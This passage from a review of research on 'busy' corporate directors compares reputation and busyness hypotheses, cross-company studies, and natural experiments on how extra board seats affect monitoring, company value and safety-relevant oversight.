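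A lack of time and the effort of learning a company probably harm a director's monitoring more than their advice, which relies less on knowledge of the particular company. A busy director could therefore suit a company that mostly wants advice, but not one whose managers need close checking.

The hypotheses still differ in what they predict when each is taken alone, and researchers can test several of these predictions with company data.

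| Question | Reputation hypothesis | Busyness hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Why do some directors hold many seats? | Companies reward good monitoring | The director gains from each seat, while the other boards bear the lost hours |
| What happens when a director takes another seat? | Little harm to existing boards, and more reason to protect a good name | Less time for every existing board |
| What happens in a crisis at one company? | The director works harder there to protect their reputation | Other boards lose hours, and the least prestigious loses the largest share |
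| How does a busy board treat a failing chief executive? | It acts sooner, because its members are able monitors | It acts later, or not at all |
| What happens to a company's value when a busy director leaves? | It falls | It rises |
| Where is the effect strongest? | Where shareholders choose directors, and at a director's most prestigious company | At companies that take long to learn, and at a director's least prestigious company |
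| What would a limit on seats do? | Exclude some of the best monitors and reduce the reward for monitoring well | Leave more hours for each remaining board |

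## Comparisons across companies with busy and less busy boards

Boards set their chief executives' pay, and outsiders can see it, so pay is an obvious place to look for the effects of busy directors. Core, Holthausen and Larcker (1999), in *Corporate governance, chief executive officer compensation, and firm performance*, studied 205 large American companies between 1982 and 1984. They estimated how pay varied with a company's size, performance, risk, board make-up and ownership. Chief executives earned more where outside directors sat on more than three other boards.

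The busyness hypothesis predicts that companies with busy directors will pay their chief executives more. But a company that is hard to run may also need both an expensive chief executive and eminent directors who sit on other boards. Core and colleagues therefore isolated the part of pay that the board and ownership variables predicted, and found that companies with more of it later had weaker profits and share returns. That makes it less likely that the higher pay simply reflects a harder job, but the measure combines busy directors with many other features, such as a large board or a chief executive who also chairs it. So it can't show that busy directors in particular led to poor results, although later papers on busy boards sometimes cite it as if it did.

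### Two studies of the 1990s

*Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard, 2003) uses 1995 data on 3,190 American companies with at least $100 million in assets. Of the 23,673 directors, 84% held one seat in the sample and 5.5% held three or more. Directors with three or more seats held about half of those seats at companies in the Forbes 500, a list of the largest American companies.

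Companies with at least one such director looked better on most financial measures. Their operating income averaged 14.6% of assets, compared with 9.6% at other companies. Their market-to-book ratio, which is the market's valuation of a company divided by the accounting value of its assets, averaged 2.43, compared with 1.87. But these companies were also more than six times as large on average, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit sought-after directors. In the same data, directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another, which suggests that success helps directors too.

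Ferris and colleagues related the number of seats directors held in 1995 to company performance in 1997, allowing for other differences between companies, and found no sign that busy directors did harm. Companies whose directors held many seats were also no more likely to face lawsuits for securities fraud. Directors with three or more seats served on more committees and attended more committee meetings than their colleagues. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that they shirk, because boards probably give committee work to the members they rate most highly, and other companies want to recruit the same people.

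Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. Their fixed-effects regression compares each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between companies, such as their history or culture. A company's market-to-book ratio was 0.04 lower when it had a busy board, which is roughly 2% of the typical 1995 ratio of about 2. They cite an earlier estimate of a difference of the same size when a board of eight adds a ninth director. Return on assets was 0.24 percentage points lower with a busy board, which they describe as not particularly large.

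The two papers reach different results partly because they measure busyness differently. Ferris and colleagues mostly used the average number of seats per director. Fich and Shivdasani also found no significant relation when they used averages in their own data. They argue that averages mislead because a few directors hold so many seats. In 1993 the three outside directors of the casino company MGM Grand held 11 seats in total, an average of almost four, but one of them held eight. The six outside directors at Clorox, which makes household products, averaged fewer than three seats each, but half of them held three or more. Fich and Shivdasani therefore classed Clorox's board as busy, but not MGM Grand's.

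A good reason to prefer the measure that picks out Clorox is that a board can probably work around one overstretched member more easily than three. Still, a result that depends on how "busy" is defined deserves some suspicion. The papers may also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Fich and Shivdasani's data, the estimate for average seats was also negative, at about −0.08 for each extra seat per outside director, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

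### Dismissals and share prices

Dismissing a failing chief executive is the board's job, so forced departures are a more direct test of a board than market value, which many other things affect. Fich and Shivdasani counted 58 forced departures in 2,844 years of chief executives' service, or about 2% a year. After a 50% decline in return on assets relative to the industry, the chance of a forced departure rose by 3.5 percentage points where the board was not busy, but by only 0.6 points where it was. For boards on which outside directors held at least half the seats, the figures were 6.9 and 1.5 points. Busy boards of this kind were not detectably more likely than insider-dominated boards to dismiss a chief executive in response to poor performance.

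This is the paper's most direct evidence on monitoring, but it rests on few cases. Busy boards made up 21% of the sample, so if dismissals had been evenly spread, about 12 of the 58 would have been at companies with busy boards. Some of the 58 are guesses, since companies often present a dismissal as a resignation. The researchers counted a departure as forced if, for example, the chief executive was under 60 and the Wall Street Journal reported no reason such as illness or a new job.

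Investors, too, seemed to see busy directors as a drawback. On the day a busy director's voluntary departure was announced, the company's shares rose by an average of 1.3% more than market movements would explain. The rise was 0.9% for directors with fewer seats, and 2.2% in the 18 cases where a departure meant that the board was no longer busy. When a director accepted a seat that took their total to three or more, shares in the companies they already served fell by about 1%. These samples are also small, with 45 departures of busy directors and 106 cases of a new seat, and investors may react to a departure for reasons other than the director's workload, such as an expectation that other changes are coming.

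Fich and Shivdasani's opening example has the same difficulty. Elaine Chao sat on six boards when the press named her as a future member of George W. Bush's cabinet in December 2000. After allowing for market movements, shares in the six companies rose by an average of 3.8%. Investors may have been glad to lose an overstretched director, or they may have liked the prospect of a former director in the cabinet.

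Share price changes also point to a way both papers could be right. Ferris and colleagues found that shares rose by an average of 0.41% at 84 companies that announced the appointment of a director with three or more seats. At the 41 companies that previously had no such director, they rose by an average of 2.12%. Fich and Shivdasani point out that shares at the other 43 must therefore have fallen by an average of 1.22%. The first busy director may bring experience and contacts that the board lacks, while the third or fourth adds little of either and has just as little time.

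### Why young companies may benefit

Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) found that busy boards were common at American companies that had recently listed on a stock exchange, and that busy directors helped create value there. They attribute this benefit to the directors' experience with the marketing, legal and accounting problems of going public. The benefit weakened five to ten years after listing.

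In *Better directors or distracted directors?*, Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao looked for the same pattern outside the United States. They used the usual definitions of busy directors and busy boards, and their sample covers 20,612 company-years between 1999 and 2012. Across all companies, a busy board was associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.02 lower, roughly 2% of the median of 0.96, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

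The paper also gives a much larger effect, which looks like a misreading. According to its text, a one-percent increase in busy independent directors lowers the market-to-book ratio by 0.046. But its descriptive table records the busy share on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.046 is the difference in the ratio between a board with no busy independent directors and one where all of them are busy. An increase of ten percentage points would lower the ratio by about 0.005.

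For companies listed for seven years or less, the relationship reversed. Having all busy directors rather than none was associated with a market-to-book ratio about 0.18 higher, almost a fifth of the median. The benefit disappeared once a company had been listed for about 11 years. For the older companies in the same regression, the estimate was still negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the evidence that busy directors help young companies looks stronger here than the evidence that they hurt mature ones.

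The explanation in both papers is that young companies need advice and contacts more than monitoring. A company that has just listed may never have dealt with stock analysts or large investors, or got an acquisition approved by regulators. A director who has done these things at three other companies can save the new one from expensive mistakes in a short phone call. Well-known directors may also reassure investors who know little about the company. As the company matures, its managers learn to do these things themselves but still need monitoring.

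This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that advice relies less than monitoring on knowledge of the particular company. But neither paper compares advice with monitoring directly, and other explanations are possible. A director with plenty of offers can choose the most promising young companies, which would make busy directors look useful even if they did nothing. Busy directors at young companies may also differ from those at mature ones. In the 1995 data, 15% of venture capitalists on boards held three or more seats, nearly three times the share among all directors. A venture capitalist who invested in a start-up years before it listed may own a large stake and already know the business well. That director has less to learn, and more to lose from neglecting the company, than a retired executive who joins the board of a mature manufacturer.

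The international result also has a technical weakness. The regressions include a term for young companies with busy directors, but do not appear to include one for young companies in general. Some of the apparent benefit could therefore come from a general difference in how the market values young and old companies.

Other evidence suggests that the number of busy directors matters, as well as the company's age. In *Labor Market Consequences for Busy Directors*, Ferris, Jayaraman and Liao (2019) examined 13,233 acquisitions by companies in 57 countries and found a nonlinear relation between the busyness of the buyer's board and the buyer's share price when it announced the deal. They infer that the gains from reputation and contacts outweigh the harm from overcommitment only up to some level of busyness. Over the longer term, buyers with busy boards did worse than others.

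### Attendance, committees and banks

Attendance measures directors' work more directly than market value does. Two studies from 2009, summarised in the international paper by Ferris and colleagues, suggest that busy directors do less. Jiraporn, Davidson and colleagues found that people with several seats were more likely to miss board meetings. Jiraporn, Singh and Lee found that they served on fewer committees, the reverse of the result for 1995. The attendance finding is consistent with Masulis and Mobbs's finding that directors skip meetings at their less prestigious companies. Attendance is still a crude measure of attention, because a director can attend every meeting without reading the papers.

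The studies of banks also seem to conflict. Elyasiani and Zhang (2015) found that American bank holding companies performed better when their directors were busier, while Cooper and Uzun (2012) found that banks whose directors held more seats took more risk. Both findings could be true, because risky lending can raise a bank's profits for years before the losses arrive. Good performance in a calm period is therefore weak evidence that the board was watching the risks. Fich and Shivdasani excluded banks on the grounds that regulation may limit what bank boards do.

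Studies of single countries have also produced mixed results. Researchers have found that busy directors are associated with higher company value in Italy and with weaker monitoring of chief executives in Australia. In India, one study found that company value was lower when independent directors held more board seats, and another found that it was higher.

### What a seat count leaves out

Some of this conflict comes from how the studies measure busyness. Almost all of them set the threshold at three board seats, but the proportion of directors above it varies widely between datasets.

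| Study | Seats counted | Directors with three or more seats | Busy boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferris and colleagues, US companies, 1995 | At companies in the sample | 15% of the average board | Not used |
| Fich and Shivdasani, large US companies, 1989–95 | At all public companies | 52% of outside directors | 21% |
| Ferris and colleagues, US companies, 1999–2012 | At any firm | 52% of independent directors | 59% |
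| Ferris and colleagues, non-US companies, 1999–2012 | At any firm | 56% of independent directors | 68% |
| Ferris and colleagues, acquirers in 57 countries, 1999–2012 | At public and private companies | 60% of independent directors | 74% |

When 68% of boards are classed as busy, the label no longer identifies an unusual group. Private companies probably explain part of the difference, since a seat on a family firm's board can count as much as one at a multinational. But excluding private companies can understate directors' workloads. Fich and Shivdasani ignored private companies and charities, so a director with seats at one listed company and four private ones would not count as busy.

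The study's two percentages are also hard to reconcile. If 52% of outside directors were busy but only 21% of boards reached the 50% mark, many of the other boards must have fallen just short of it. The study would then often have compared boards that were nearly alike, which might help explain why the differences in value and profit were so small.

Fich and Shivdasani also tried to account for directors' full-time jobs. They used a rule from Core and colleagues that counts retired directors as busy only if they hold six or more seats. The estimated effect on the market-to-book ratio stayed at 0.04, though the evidence for it became slightly weaker. The rule does not account for how demanding a director's job is or what the director does on each board.

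Gai and Cheng, two management researchers, studied those duties and summarised their findings in *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?* (Journal of Management Studies). Governance was weaker where directors held more leadership roles, such as chair or lead independent director, and where they sat on the same type of committee at several companies. It was stronger where their committees were more varied. The result for leadership roles is expected if directors' hours are limited. The result for committees is more surprising, because a director who sits on three audit committees should be able to reuse much of what they learn. Gai and Cheng think variety helps directors divide their attention better. It is also possible that boards short of accounting expertise all rely on the same few people, in which case the shortage might be what weakens governance.

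### How able directors can hide the cost of busyness

Even a perfect measure of workload would not remove the selection problem. Companies and directors choose each other, so busy boards differ from other boards in more than their free time. Large companies, for example, are more likely to have busy boards. In the study of acquisitions, 65% of buyers in the smallest fifth had one, compared with 87% in the largest fifth. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for most of what makes a director good, because they can't observe it.

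A comparison across companies can hide the harm from busyness if abler directors hold more seats. Suppose an able director's oversight scores 10 points when they hold one seat, an ordinary director's scores 7, and each further seat takes one point off a director's score at every company they serve. Companies compete for the able directors, who end up with four seats each, while the ordinary directors hold one. Both kinds of director then score 7 at each company. A researcher who compares the companies will find no relation between seats and oversight and may conclude that busyness is harmless, even though an able director with two seats instead of four would score 9 at each.

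The bias can also make busy boards look worse than they are, if struggling companies turn to eminent directors for help.

Fich and Shivdasani found no sign that poor performance led companies to appoint busy directors. They found that busy directors were more likely to leave after poor performance, but this would make busy boards look better, so it cannot explain the negative link they found between busy boards and performance. In the international data, Ferris and colleagues found that a company's market-to-book ratio was lower in the year after it had more busy directors, while a low ratio did not predict more busy directors later. This timing makes it less likely that falling value causes busyness, but it does not rule out a third factor, such as slowing growth at a company that has become established enough to attract eminent directors. Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't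 solve this problem, because its growth and the quality of its directors both change.

The effect of another board seat may also differ between companies. Ljungqvist and Raff argue that busy directors can help or harm a company depending on how its business relates to that of the other companies they serve. An average over thousands of companies can be close to zero because the effect is small, or because large gains at some companies cancel out large losses at others.

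Even a correct estimate of how much each extra seat reduces a director's oversight would not settle whether companies should avoid busy directors, because the answer also depends on who would replace them. In the example, if a rule limited everyone to two seats, the able director would give up two of the four seats, and ordinary directors with no other seats would fill them. Total oversight at the four companies would rise from 28 points to 32, but it would fall to 26 if the replacements scored only 4 each.

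## Natural experiments on directors whose workload changed

One way around the selection problem is to follow the same directors when an outside event gives them more or less to do. Their ability doesn't change overnight, so if their companies then do better or worse, workload is a more likely cause than ability. This works only if the event affects the companies only through their directors' time, and most doubts about these studies concern that condition.

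### Elaine Chao's six boards

Elaine Chao left six boards in early 2001 to join the US cabinet. Her departure looks like a natural experiment because none of the six companies chose it. Over two days, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the news and the day before, the companies' shares rose by an average of 3.8% more than market movements would explain, with a median of 3.05%. Shares in all six companies rose, and Fich and Shivdasani searched news reports and found no other important announcement that could explain it.

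Six companies are too few to show much. The t-statistic of 2.22 implies a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and with so few observations the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6% to 8.2%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the six returns as independent. They all come from the same two days and concern the same person, so anything else that favoured companies of this kind that week could have raised several of the returns at once. Fich and Shivdasani call the case illustrative and note that Chao was one of the busiest directors in the country, which probably exaggerates the effect, and that her nomination may have improved investors' opinion of the colleagues she left behind.

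Chao also left all six boards, so the price change reflects what investors thought of replacing her and can't show whether she would have been a better director with fewer seats. *Going overboard?* (Biddle, 2020) describes University at Buffalo research that comes closer to testing that. When directors with several seats resigned from one, investors reacted positively at the company the directors left and at the companies where they stayed. But these directors chose when to resign and which seat to give up, so their resignations may have signaled something besides a lighter workload.

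### Mergers that free directors' time

When one company buys another, the target's directors usually lose their seats. Some also sit on the board of a third company that had nothing to do with the deal. That company keeps the same director, who now has one fewer commitment elsewhere.

Hauser (2018), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, compared companies whose directors had lost a board seat with others in the same industry, at the same time, whose directors had not. He also controlled for lasting characteristics of each company and director. His data cover the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies, where more than 20% of directors held several seats.

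When a merger eliminated one of a director's S&P 1500 seats, return on assets rose by about 0.3 percentage points at the companies where the director still served, or nearly $6 million in operating income at the median company. Market-to-book ratios rose too. The directors were also about 4% more likely than other directors to join a committee in the year after the merger, and about 3% more likely to become chair of one, as one would expect if they had more time.

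The main threat to this design is that the merger itself might change the director. Someone who has negotiated a sale may have learned something useful, or may become more careful after losing a seat in a takeover. Hauser tested this with withdrawn bids, in which directors had part of the experience but kept their seats. He found no evidence that bids had an effect of their own. This supports the design, though directors learn less from a failed bid than from a completed one.

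Hauser also looked at distance. The published abstract reports the largest gains when directors were far from a company's headquarters, while his longer summary refers to the distance to the company whose board seat they lost. Travel time explains the second version more directly, since a director who no longer has to fly across the country for one company has more time for the others. In either version, it is hard to see why the lessons a director learned from a merger would depend on distance.

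Daniliuc, Li and Wee (2021), in *Busy directors and firm performance*, repeated the study on an extended sample and again found gains in return on assets and in Tobin's q, a measure similar to the market-to-book ratio. The gains were greater when the target and the remaining company were in different industries. This makes it less likely that the apparent effect of freed time came from a boom in one industry that set off mergers there and also raised profits at related companies. Because the replication uses the same design as the original, it confirms the pattern but leaves some doubt about its cause. It is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Busy directors and firm performance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

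Hauser's estimate is surprisingly large. American directors report spending an average of 242 hours a year on a public company seat. If a director gave all of those hours to one remaining company, $6 million would come to about $25,000 an hour. The estimate is also slightly above the 0.24 percentage point difference that Fich and Shivdasani found between companies with and without a busy board. Yet a busy board has many overstretched directors, while Hauser's companies each have one director with one seat fewer. Selection may explain part of this, because ordinary comparisons can understate the harm from busyness if abler directors hold more seats. Losing a seat may also change more than a director's hours.

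### When the lost seat was also a connection

Directors learn things on one board that are useful on another, such as how a company dealt with a difficult regulator or who might make a good finance chief. A director who loses a seat gains time but loses this source of information. Brown, Dai and Zur (2019) used mergers to study both effects together in *Too Busy or Well-Connected?*

Brown and colleagues found in *Are Directors Holding Multiple Board Seats Too Busy or Well-Connected?* (2018) that companies performed better, on average, after one of their directors lost a seat elsewhere, as in Hauser's study. They then sorted the abolished boards by how well connected each had been. The improvement was greatest at companies whose directors had lost a seat on one of the least connected boards. Performance either did not change or got worse where the lost board had been among the best connected.

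Connections mattered much more for advising than for monitoring. Brown and colleagues measured monitoring by the quality of a company's financial reporting, and advising by its investment and strategy decisions. Both improved on average. But the improvement in advising disappeared or reversed when the director had lost a well-connected board, while the improvement in monitoring did not depend significantly on connections. This supports the idea that directors need to spend time on a company to monitor it, but can bring advice from elsewhere.

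Another possible explanation is that directors of well-connected boards, who probably get more offers, soon fill the free time with a new seat. That could make the gain disappear, but it wouldn't easily explain why some companies did worse than before, and it should also have wiped out the gain in monitoring. The best-connected boards also seem unlikely to be the ones that took the least time, since many probably belong to large companies with demanding work. The loss of connections therefore looks like the better explanation, although the merger did not assign connections at random and well-connected boards may differ in other ways.

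This result changes how to interpret Hauser's estimate of 0.3 percentage points, which is the net effect of gaining time and losing a connection, averaged over many directors. If lost connections do harm, the gain from time alone must be larger than 0.3 points, which is even more surprising. The net effect is still the relevant figure for a company deciding whether its directors should give up seats elsewhere, and it is zero or negative for some companies.

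The effect on a director's remaining companies depends heavily on which seat the director gives up. A merger can eliminate any board, including the most useful one, but a director who must drop a seat and can choose which can keep the best-connected board and leave the one that offers least. The gain at the remaining companies might then be closer to what Brown and colleagues found for poorly connected boards, while the company that offered least would lose a director.

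Brown and colleagues also found that companies' performance and financial reporting improved less when the director who lost a seat was a chief executive or finance chief elsewhere than when the director was not an executive. They suggest that these executives put the extra time into their main job.

### When a colleague dies

Unlike a merger, which reduces a director's work, the death of a colleague adds to it. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, use Apple as an example. If a member of Apple's audit committee dies, the other committee members have to cover that person's work, at least until a replacement is ready. If one of them also sits on the board of company B, that director has less time for B, so B belongs to the treated group. Company C also shares a director with Apple, but that director was not on a committee with the person who died, so C belongs to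 the comparison group. Both directors have lost a colleague, but only B's has taken over committee work.

The researchers found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007. These deaths affected directors at 2,551 other companies, 843 of them in the treated group. The clearest test uses sudden deaths, since investors may already have expected a death after a long illness. Shares in treated companies fell by 1.55% on average, after adjusting for market movements. Shares in the comparison companies rose by 0.19%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of the extra work is the difference, −1.74 percentage points.

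The fall was larger when the shared committee was the audit committee, and when the director or the board was already busy. Falato and colleagues repeated the test with 189 deaths of chief executives, which create a lot of work for some directors, and found a somewhat larger effect in a smaller sample. In the longer term, the quality of earnings reports at treated companies got worse, and chief executives took more for themselves. These longer-term results matter because they don't depend on investors' immediate reactions.

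The share price result is open to doubt. Investors in company B would have had to notice a director's death at Apple, find out that one of B's directors sat on the same committee, and work out what this meant for B, all within a short time. Some professional investors may do this, but it seems a lot to expect. The fall of nearly 2% in company value is also hard to explain by hours alone. If an audit committee seat takes about 70 hours a year and three surviving members share the work, each has to find about 23 more hours, which B's board might handle without such a large loss.

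Committee colleagues may also have known the dead director better than other directors did, or have skills that are in short supply, in which case the loss could hurt them for reasons unrelated to workload. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, raise the further concern that a death creates uncertainty about the effect of replacing the director. They also report 220 sudden deaths, so many of the 1,084 company observations in that test relate to the same death and are not fully independent. The evidence seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

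### Illness, awards and trouble elsewhere

Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, studied a wider range of distractions at S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013. The personal distractions were serious illness or injury and major national or international awards. The others came from a second company where the director had an important role, and included takeovers, a change of chief executive, misconduct investigations, financial distress and falling performance. A director counted as distracted if such events took up at least half of the company's financial year, or at least a quarter for illness and injury.

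By this measure, 21.9% of independent directors were distracted in a typical year, so each director's attention to a given company lapsed about once every five years.

Distracted directors were 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of a company's board meetings, an increase equal to half the 2.4% rate among all directors in the sample. They also traded the company's shares less often, which Masulis and Zhang interpret as a sign that they knew less about the company. More of them left the board unexpectedly within two years.

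Masulis and Zhang followed each company as the proportion of distracted directors on its board changed. A rise of one standard deviation in that proportion lowered return on assets by 2.9% and the logarithm of Tobin's q by 3.76% at the median company. These appear to be proportional changes, so a return on assets of 10% would fall to about 9.7%. Accounting quality suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions suffered mainly when the distracted directors had acquisition experience.

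Falling share performance at another company affected 17,169 of the 24,210 director-years with any distraction. This is the weak point, because when a director's two companies do badly in the same year, the director may be bad at the job, or the same downturn may have hit both. Masulis and Zhang therefore left out companies with major customer or supplier links to the troubled one and, in further tests, recessions. They found consistent results when they used only personal distractions and professional ones unrelated to poor performance. An illness is particularly useful here because it isn't evidence of how the director's other companies are doing.

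They also looked at outside directors with ties to the company, such as business relationships, who are less able to check its managers. Distracting these directors had no significant effect, which suggests that the results for independent directors reflect lost oversight rather than some misfortune that strikes companies and their directors together. Another test, similar to the study of deaths, used cases where a committee colleague at a second company fell ill or left. The effects were in the same direction but weaker, which is some reason to think a colleague's absence matters less than Falato and colleagues' share price figures imply.

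Trouble at a director's main employer may matter even more than trouble on another board. Stein and Zhao (2024), who studied this kind of distraction, note that about a third of new independent directors at S&P 500 companies in 2018 were also top executives at other companies. They argue that such directors put their own company first when it does badly. This seems very likely, but it is hard to distinguish from the possibility that an executive whose company is failing was a weak director all along.

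### Shocks in other industries

Renjie and Verwijmeren tried to avoid this problem by looking at whole industries, because one director is unlikely to affect every carmaker in the country. Suppose two similar companies each have a director who also sits on another board, and only one of those other boards is a carmaker's. When the car industry has an unusually turbulent quarter, the carmaker's director probably has less time for their other company, which can then be compared with the similar company whose director has no carmaker seat.

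They divided companies into 49 industries. An industry counted as turbulent in a given quarter if the volatility of its shares had risen, compared with most of the previous year, and the rise was among the ten largest. Each director then received a distraction score for each company, based on their seats in other industries. A seat at another company counts only while its industry is turbulent, and has a weight of

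w = min(1, value of the other company ÷ value of this company).

A seat at a company of equal or greater value therefore counts fully, while a seat at a company worth half as much counts half. The company's score is the sum of these weights divided by its number of outside directors. For example, if a $2 billion company has eight outside directors and one also serves on the board of a $1 billion carmaker, then in a turbulent quarter for cars that director's score is 0.5 and the company's is about 0.06.

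Among companies with any distraction, the average score was 0.205, equivalent to about 1.6 fully distracted directors out of eight. Distraction at this level lowered Tobin's q by 2.3% to 3.3% compared with no distraction, depending on the control variables. Share returns were 0.72 percentage points lower over the quarter.

The most obvious alternative explanation is a direct spillover between industries, which the evidence makes less likely but doesn't rule out. Companies recruit directors from industries that matter to their business, so a shock to carmakers could hurt a company whatever its directors were doing. But in that case good news for carmakers should usually help the company, and Renjie and Verwijmeren found that value fell after both positive and negative shocks. The results also held when they removed shocks from supplier and customer industries, and when they excluded oil and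 gas, where a boom can hurt other industries.

The size of the effect is again a reason for caution. A company valued at 20 times its annual profit would lose only 1.25% of its value by earning nothing for a quarter, which is less than half of the 3% fall. Investors might expect longer-lasting damage, but some of the fall may have another cause.

Directors' observed behaviour changed much less than company value. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of distraction raised a director's chance of missing more than a quarter of meetings by 10%, from about 2.0% to 2.2%. Renjie and Verwijmeren point out that their data record only whether attendance fell below 75%, so a director who went from attending every meeting to attending 80% of them would show no change. The attendance figures therefore probably understate how far attention fell, and most of the mechanism linking distraction to company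 value remains unobserved.

Managers became less active when directors were distracted. Companies invested slightly less and made fewer acquisitions, and the acquisitions they did make were not noticeably worse. Renjie and Verwijmeren think it more likely that managers put in less effort when directors were pushing them less than that they were waiting for busy directors to approve their plans, because investment and acquisitions didn't pick up once the distraction had passed.

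### How directors ration their attention

The weights in that score reflect earlier work by Masulis and Mobbs, who found that directors favour their larger and more prestigious companies. Large companies might also run better meetings, which could explain this pattern, so Masulis and Mobbs looked at outside events that moved a company up a director's own ranking. Attendance at that company rose afterwards, and its performance improved. The main doubt is whether those events also affected the company in other ways.

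They also found that directors quickly left a lower-ranked company when its performance suffered, but were more reluctant to leave a higher-ranked one. A small company in difficulty may therefore lose a director altogether, rather than just some of the director's time as in the time-allocation model.

When more of a board's independent directors ranked the company highly, the board dismissed chief executives less often overall, but its dismissals responded more strongly to poor performance. This is close to what careful monitoring should produce. However, the result comes from comparing different companies, and directors may have ranked the better-run ones more highly.

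Ljungqvist and Raff (2017), in *Busy Directors*, asked whether extra work at one company always takes attention from another. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 brokerage firms closed their research departments, which ended an analyst's coverage of an American listed company in more than 4,000 cases. With fewer analysts checking a company from outside, its directors monitored it more closely. On average, those who also sat on other boards monitored those other companies less.

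When the two companies had a lot in common, for instance by being in related industries, directors instead increased their monitoring at both. Presumably, what they learned about one company helped them understand the other. This fits Daniliuc and colleagues' finding that a lost seat brings greater gains when the two companies are in different industries, and it is a good reason not to treat all second seats as equally harmful.

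Ljungqvist and Raff also studied the other directors on a distracted director's board. When the shock was large enough to matter, these colleagues usually reduced their monitoring too. In a crisis, however, they increased it to make up for the distracted director. A board may therefore be more resilient in an emergency than in ordinary times, provided its directors recognize the emergency. These results are less secure than the basic finding that attention spills over, because they come from a working paper that uses indirect measures to divide companies into related and unrelated pairs.

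### What profits and share prices leave out

| Study | What changed the workload | Main financial result | What directors did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser | A merger abolished another board | Return on assets up 0.3 points per lost seat | Joined and chaired more committees |
| Brown and colleagues | A merger abolished another board | Gains on average, none or losses after losing a well-connected seat | Not measured directly |
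| Falato and colleagues | A committee colleague died suddenly | Shares down 1.74% relative to the comparison group | Took over committee work |
| Masulis and Zhang | Illness, awards or events at another company | Return on assets down 2.9% per standard deviation of distraction | Missed more meetings, traded less, left more often |
| Renjie and Verwijmeren | Turbulence in another industry | Tobin's q down 2.3% to 3.3% | Missed slightly more meetings |

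Each design has a different weakness. For example, a director might learn something from a merger but not from an illness. Deaths add work and mergers remove it, and the estimated effects point in opposite directions, as they should. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that, at the average listed American company, an outside director with somewhat more time does the job somewhat better, unless gaining that time means losing a valuable connection. The exact sizes of the effects are much less reliable, and several look too large for the hours involved.

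None of these studies measures hours. They compare directors who have more time with the same or similar directors who have less, but don't show whether the change was from 100 hours to 120 or from 250 to 300. Hauser's result implies that directors still had useful work to do, since otherwise freeing their time would have made no difference. But such an improvement can't show how many hours would be enough, because even a director who had 1,000 hours could still find a use for another.

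The samples are also narrow, since every study uses listed American companies. Masulis and Zhang exclude banks and utilities, as do Renjie and Verwijmeren. Masulis and Zhang's company-level tests also leave out companies that have two classes of shares or a director who owns more than half the shares, because independent directors have less influence there. The estimates may not apply to private companies or to those whose founder can outvote all other shareholders.

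A bigger problem for judging safety is that profits and share prices measure returns to shareholders. If an accident would cost shareholders $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, a perfectly informed share price would reflect only the $5 billion. A board that delays a product for more testing may lower this year's profit even if the delay was wise, and studies of this kind would record that as a worse result. Financial reporting quality is closer to a measure of oversight, and three of the studies found that it responded to directors' attention, which is encouraging. But a company with good accounts can still have a dangerous product.

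Renjie and Verwijmeren found that managers invest less while the board is distracted, but whether this is harmful depends on the outcome being considered. It probably hurts shareholders in a typical company, while at a company whose greatest danger comes from moving too quickly, some inactivity might reduce the risk. The study gives no reason to expect distracted boards to be safer, since managers could cut back on safety work as easily as on acquisitions, and it doesn't show which they would cut.

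These methods also can't reliably detect effects on rare disasters. Suppose that a company with an attentive board has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that distraction doubles it. A sample of 10,000 company-years, half of them with distracted boards, would have on average five disasters in the attentive half and ten in the distracted half. But if distraction had no effect, at least ten of 15 disasters would still fall in the distracted half about 15% of the time. Masulis and Zhang's company-level sample has 12,524 company-years, so even a doubling of the risk could easily go undetected. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the sample would contain no cases from which to estimate an effect.

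## How technical complexity changes a board's workload

How much a director learns in an hour of board work must depend somewhat on the company, although studies of busy directors treat the hour as roughly the same everywhere. An outside director can learn a good deal about a supermarket chain from an hour with its accounts, but a director without an engineering background may learn very little from an hour with the test results for a flight-control system. If some companies take much longer to understand, a time budget that is adequate at one may fall well short at another.

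Finance researchers have long studied what they call complex companies, but they mostly mean complexity that has little to do with engineering.

### What researchers mean by a complex company

*Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) treats a company as complex if its chief executive needs a lot of advice. The signs it uses are large size, several lines of business and heavy debt. A chief executive who runs both a railway and a chemicals business can use advisers who know each industry, and a company with heavy debt may benefit from directors who understand lenders. The paper treats heavy research spending separately, as a sign that the managers' own knowledge of the company is especially important.

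*Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2011, defines complexity differently. It combines three measures into one score: the number of business and geographic segments, research spending relative to assets, and the share of assets other than property, plant and equipment. It therefore counts research spending toward a company's complexity, while the other paper treats it as a reason to have more insiders on the board.

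In *Board Size and Firm Complexity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Loughran, McDonald and Yang of the University of Notre Dame criticise such measures as crude. They instead counted how often 53 words, such as "lawsuit", "derivatives" and "segments", appeared in American companies' annual reports. The words fall into six groups: finance, law, accounting, hedging, international business and the form of the organisation. None of the groups concerns technology, so a dangerous flaw in a product would probably not raise a company's score until it led to lawsuits.

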